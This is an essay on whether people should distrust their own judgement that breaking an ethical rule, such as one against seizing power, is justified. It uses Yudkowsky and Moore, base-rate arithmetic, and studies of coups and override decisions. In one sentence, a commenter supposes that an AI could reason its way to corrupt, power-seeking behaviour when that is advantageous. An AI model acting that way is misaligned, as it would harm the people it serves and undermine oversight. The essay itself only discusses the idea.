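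Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people should distrust judgements like this one. His main example is seizing power. Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs:

1. Evolution has shaped people so that they sometimes sincerely believe an act will help others when it will mainly help themselves. A revolutionary may honestly think his tribe needs him to replace its corrupt leaders, and then become corrupt in turn, because ancestors who did the same left descendants.
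2. Seizing power would therefore seem right to him whether or not it was, so the fact that it seems right is weak evidence that it is.
3. He can't see past the bias by looking harder, because a biased impression feels like simply seeing how things are.
4. People who act on such impressions often cause terrible harm.
5. So even a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, should keep certain prohibitions when breaking them seems best. These include the prohibitions on murder and on cheating to gain power.

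Yudkowsky words the rule to forbid seizing power even when doing so *would* benefit the tribe. He expects that if the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seems* to benefit the tribe, people would reply that in their case it really would.

He doesn't think these acts are wrong in themselves, and he wouldn't apply the rule to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates. He regards corruption by power as a biological adaptation that would not arise in them by itself. In the comments on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a reader replied that an AI could also reason its way to corrupt behaviour if circumstances made it advantageous.

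The philosopher G. E. Moore had made a similar argument in "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that if keeping a rule is useful in a large majority of cases, breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong. We know too little about the effects of our acts to outweigh that probability, and our judgement is biased because we usually want one of the results that breaking the rule would bring. He concluded that some breaches would be right, but that we can never know which, so we should never break such a rule.

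### The argument in numbers

Suppose the official is tempted 1,000 times in her career to break an office rule, and breaking it would be justified in 50 of those cases (5%). Suppose also that 45 of those 50 (90%) seem justified to her. How far she should trust her sense that a breach is justified depends on her false-alarm rate for justification, which is the share of unjustified breaches that seem justified to her.

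| False-alarm rate | Unjustified breaches that seem justified | All breaches that seem justified | Share of these that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 235 | 19% |
| 5% | about 48 | about 93 | 49% |
| 1% | about 10 | about 55 | 83% |

In general, if a share *b* of tempting breaches are justified, a share *s* of those seem so, and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the last column is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

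A well-intentioned agent breaks a rule only when she thinks it is permissible to do so. If her false-alarm rate is 20%, about four in five of the breaches she commits will still be wrong. If it is 1%, only about one in six will be, and Moore's advice never to break the rule could do more harm than good. She can't find out either her false-alarm rate or her detection rate by introspection, because the cases she gets wrong seem to her just like the ones she gets right.

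A breach that is probably unjustified could still be worth the risk. With a 19% chance of being justified, a breach would do more good than harm on average if the good from a justified breach were more than about four times the harm from an unjustified one. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked about a case where killing one person would save 500. Another replied that higher stakes make it even more important not to rely on a possibly corrupted judgement. That is true if the person also misjudges the size of the benefit, since whatever makes a breach seem justified can also make them believe that 500 lives are at stake when only five are. But if someone else has reliably established that 500 lives are at stake, the larger number is a real reason to act.

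The result also depends on how often breaking the rule is justified. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription looks dangerous, but they can override it. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged only 7.3% of 382 warnings clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so warnings in general may be better. If doctors were right to override the other 93%, then even if unjustified overrides seemed justified 20% of the time, about 98% of the overrides that seemed justified would be. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies strongly to murder, which is almost never justified, but only weakly to a badly designed rule.

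### What evidence there is for a high false-alarm rate

Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often people are mistaken when they judge a wrong to be justified. He says that "some historical statistics" seem to justify the prohibitions, but doesn't say which. In a companion post, *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), he adds that his own moral inhibitions have protected him from very deep mistakes he didn't know he was making. His evolutionary explanation, if true, would show why people misjudge wrongs as justified, but not how often they do.

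Some readers also doubted that power changes people. One pointed out that doing favours for friends makes a builder a good friend but a politician corrupt, so a person could become corrupt by behaving as before. *Does power corrupt?* calls the question hard to settle. It describes Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a corrupt person who gained power and was much the same before and after he became a billionaire. If that is the usual pattern, we can learn little about people who mean well from many of history's tyrants.

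Military coups probably offer the closest thing to the statistics Yudkowsky had in mind, since plotters often claim to act for the nation. *Are coups good for democracy?* (2016), by Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, studied what followed coups against dictatorships. Wright, Geddes and colleagues summarise the team's research as showing that coups occasionally lead to democracy but more often to new dictatorships and more human rights violations. However, *Coups and Democracy* (2013) found that competitive elections followed most of the successful coups after 1991, though they had rarely followed earlier ones. But according to a 2016 post on Oxford University Press's blog, elections are a poor sign of democracy because rulers can use them to entrench themselves.

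The success rate of coups depends on the period and on how success is defined. Even an agreed figure would not reveal the plotters' false-alarm rate, because some plotters never believed they were serving anyone but themselves, and the records omit people who considered a coup and decided against it.

Studies of drug warnings come closer to the last column of the table, because reviewers check whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the overall share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, where 85 of 289 overrides of kidney warnings were appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which sampled the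 doctors who overrode most often, 338 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings (68.2%) were appropriate. The doctors in these studies were ignoring a computer's advice rather than a moral prohibition, and some may have dismissed the warnings without thinking. The range still suggests that no single rate will apply to every rule.

It won't apply to every person either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data came from one US city, so the split may differ elsewhere.

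The 10% would be right to trust themselves if they knew they were in the 10%. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), Scott Alexander makes a similar point about assassinating a bad leader. Someone might correctly foresee that a better ruler would take over peacefully, but far more people believe they can foresee such things than actually can. Confidence alone is therefore a poor reason for anyone to think they are an exception.

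### Allowing for the bias

Yudkowsky argues in *Ethical Injunctions* that reasoning about one's own biases can be corrupt too, so someone who corrects for her bias and still thinks it best to break the rule may be wrong. In the table, even if the official considers her bias on Friday, she only has to put her false-alarm rate at 1% instead of 20% for her confidence that she may skip the call to rise from 19% to 83%. Yudkowsky therefore warns against waiting until you are tempted before deciding whether you know better than your ethics.

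His second reason for such rules is that some acts usually go well but occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person never considered. Suppose a kind of lie gains 1 point 99 times in 100 and loses 1,000 points the other time. Each lie loses about 9 points on average, but someone who has told 50 of them has a 61% chance of having seen no disaster, and may conclude that such lies are safe.

Yudkowsky's strongest example is self-deception. He thinks false beliefs have sometimes made people better off, but he compares this to winning the lottery, because nobody can know in advance which ticket to buy. People who deceive themselves also lose the information they would need to estimate the harm.

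### Rules that don't match people's weaknesses

One commenter on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* thought it would be a surprising coincidence if the limits we need because of our biases were exactly those of conventional morality. Another pointed out that our prohibitions came from biological and cultural evolution, not from anyone reflecting on human biases.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim an exact match, and says he has had to make his own ethics much stricter than what he learned from his parents and others he looked up to. His argument gives less support to conventional rules than it first seems to. Suppose the Sumerian lord who traded in slaves had felt an urge to hide a runaway, against custom. He would have lost money and perhaps his standing by hiding the man, so he would have had no selfish reason to think it right. A bias towards acts that benefit oneself is no reason to distrust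 a judgement that goes against one's own interests.

Moore's version is less helpful to the runaway. He recommends keeping a rule without exception only if it is both generally useful and generally practised, but he thinks there is a strong probability in favour of following even a bad custom. The lord would also have had to judge whether the custom was useful, and everyone he knew would have told him that it was.

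### Hiding behind a rule

Keeping a rule can be self-serving too. The official might suspect that an applicant deserves an exception but refuse him because he has no letter from his sister. A refusal is quicker to write up, and the official can tell herself that she is right not to trust her own wish to bend the rules.

One commenter considered the case of killing 10,000 people for a 10% chance of saving a million. The commenter worried that people who dread becoming mass murderers might, without noticing, exaggerate their own untrustworthiness until the calculation no longer required them to kill. Another, who favoured maximising welfare but hated breaking certain rules, called Yudkowsky's argument an "all-too-convenient" way to reconcile the two.

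Yudkowsky says that the people he has seen arguing with their ethics always want more leniency. That is only his impression, and it would miss anyone who uses a rule as an excuse, since she has no need to argue with it. But he does accept that the direction of the bias matters. He imagines creatures that overestimate how much their self-benefiting acts harm others. They would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. By the same reasoning, the official should distrust whichever option benefits her, and be as suspicious of a convenient refusal to break a rule as of a convenient breach.

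### Whether self-distrust defeats itself

If the official can't trust her judgement that a wrong is justified, it is unclear why she should trust her judgement that she ought to follow the rule. She estimates her own bias with the same mind, so that estimate may be biased too. Yudkowsky's remark that reasoning about bias can be corrupt also applies to his own reasoning.

The argument survives if the distrust is limited. On a Tuesday morning, with no file in front of her, the official can consider whether phoning relatives prevents mistakes, and her wish to go home on Friday will influence her much less. Her Tuesday judgement only has to be better than her Friday one, not certain. Adam Smith likewise thought that people judge their conduct more fairly when they are calm. This reply fails if her interest never goes away. If the rule saved her work every day, for example, she would have no neutral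 moment in which to assess it.

### Reasons that need no error rate

Some reasons for keeping a rule would apply even to someone whose judgement was perfect. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a priest who hears a murderer's confession. Breaking his silence might save a life. But if priests made exceptions for murderers, murderers wouldn't confess, and the priest would never have the chance to save anyone this way.

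Moore adds that a justified breach encourages unjustified ones, because people copy the act and overlook the special circumstances. The person herself will also find it easier to approve of the same act next time. Rules are also easier to check. As one of Yudkowsky's commenters noted, it is usually clear whether someone lied, but much harder to establish whether she did what was best overall. Yudkowsky agreed that he hadn't given this enough thought.

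These reasons are strongest when other people rely on the rule or can see someone breaking it. They are weaker if the official skips one phone call that nobody will ever hear about, and she also has the least to stop her in that case.

### Getting someone else to decide

The official could ask a colleague before breaking a rule. Suppose the colleague approves 90% of the justified breaches she brings him and 20% of the unjustified ones, and that his mistakes are independent of hers. Of the 235 breaches that seemed justified to her, he would approve about 41 justified ones and 38 unjustified ones. About 52% of the breaches he approved would be justified, compared with 19% of all 235.

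If he also wants to go home and approves 80% of the unjustified breaches, the share would be only 21%. She could also weaken the check by choosing which facts to tell him, or by asking someone else whenever he said no. If she could ask five independent colleagues, each with a 20% chance of approving an unjustified breach, she would have a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. So the office should choose the reviewer, and a single refusal should be final.

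### Deciding in advance

Outside review takes time, and the official may have nobody to ask at ten to five on a Friday. She could instead write a list of exceptions in advance, such as skipping the call if the file already shows the relative has been evicted. That would allow some of the justified breaches without relying on her judgement at the time.

The exceptions to a rule are hard to foresee. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman discovered them and let them stay, and they decided not to warn him that they were going to sink the ferry. The sinking killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky says he can't condemn the decision, and he doubts he could endorse a rule with no exceptions.

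Leaving room for unforeseen exceptions brings back the problem of whether to trust one's own judgement. Alexander tentatively suggests not doing anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that your opponents would exploit you for keeping it. He admits that people eager to break a norm will always find signs that it has broken down. A commenter on *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that a rule has to apply even when the person following it thinks it gives the wrong answer, because otherwise it would forbid the official only what she already thought she shouldn't do.

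### Using the results of similar cases

Base rates are usually more accurate than people's predictions about themselves, so the official could also ask how often skipping the call has led to a wrong refusal. The answer depends heavily on which group of cases she counts. A doctor would get very different answers from the studies of kidney warnings and of drug interactions, and a plotter would prefer to count elections after 1991. Someone who is already tempted can pick whichever group suits her, so she should choose the group beforehand or let someone else choose it.

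For minor rules, she can collect her own figures without breaking any. Whenever she feels sure that a call would be pointless, she could write that down and then phone anyway. If the call changed her decision in 8 of 40 such cases, skipping it would have been a mistake about 20% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 36%). She wouldn't need to know her false-alarm rate, because she would be directly measuring how often her confidence was misplaced. She would still miss some mistakes, since a sister might lie about having a spare room.

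A person can test her own judgement on a low-stakes decision that comes up every week, because she can count how often she was right. She can't repeat a coup or a killing enough times to learn how often it would be justified, so for such acts she has to rely on other people's results and on rules she adopted before she was tempted.
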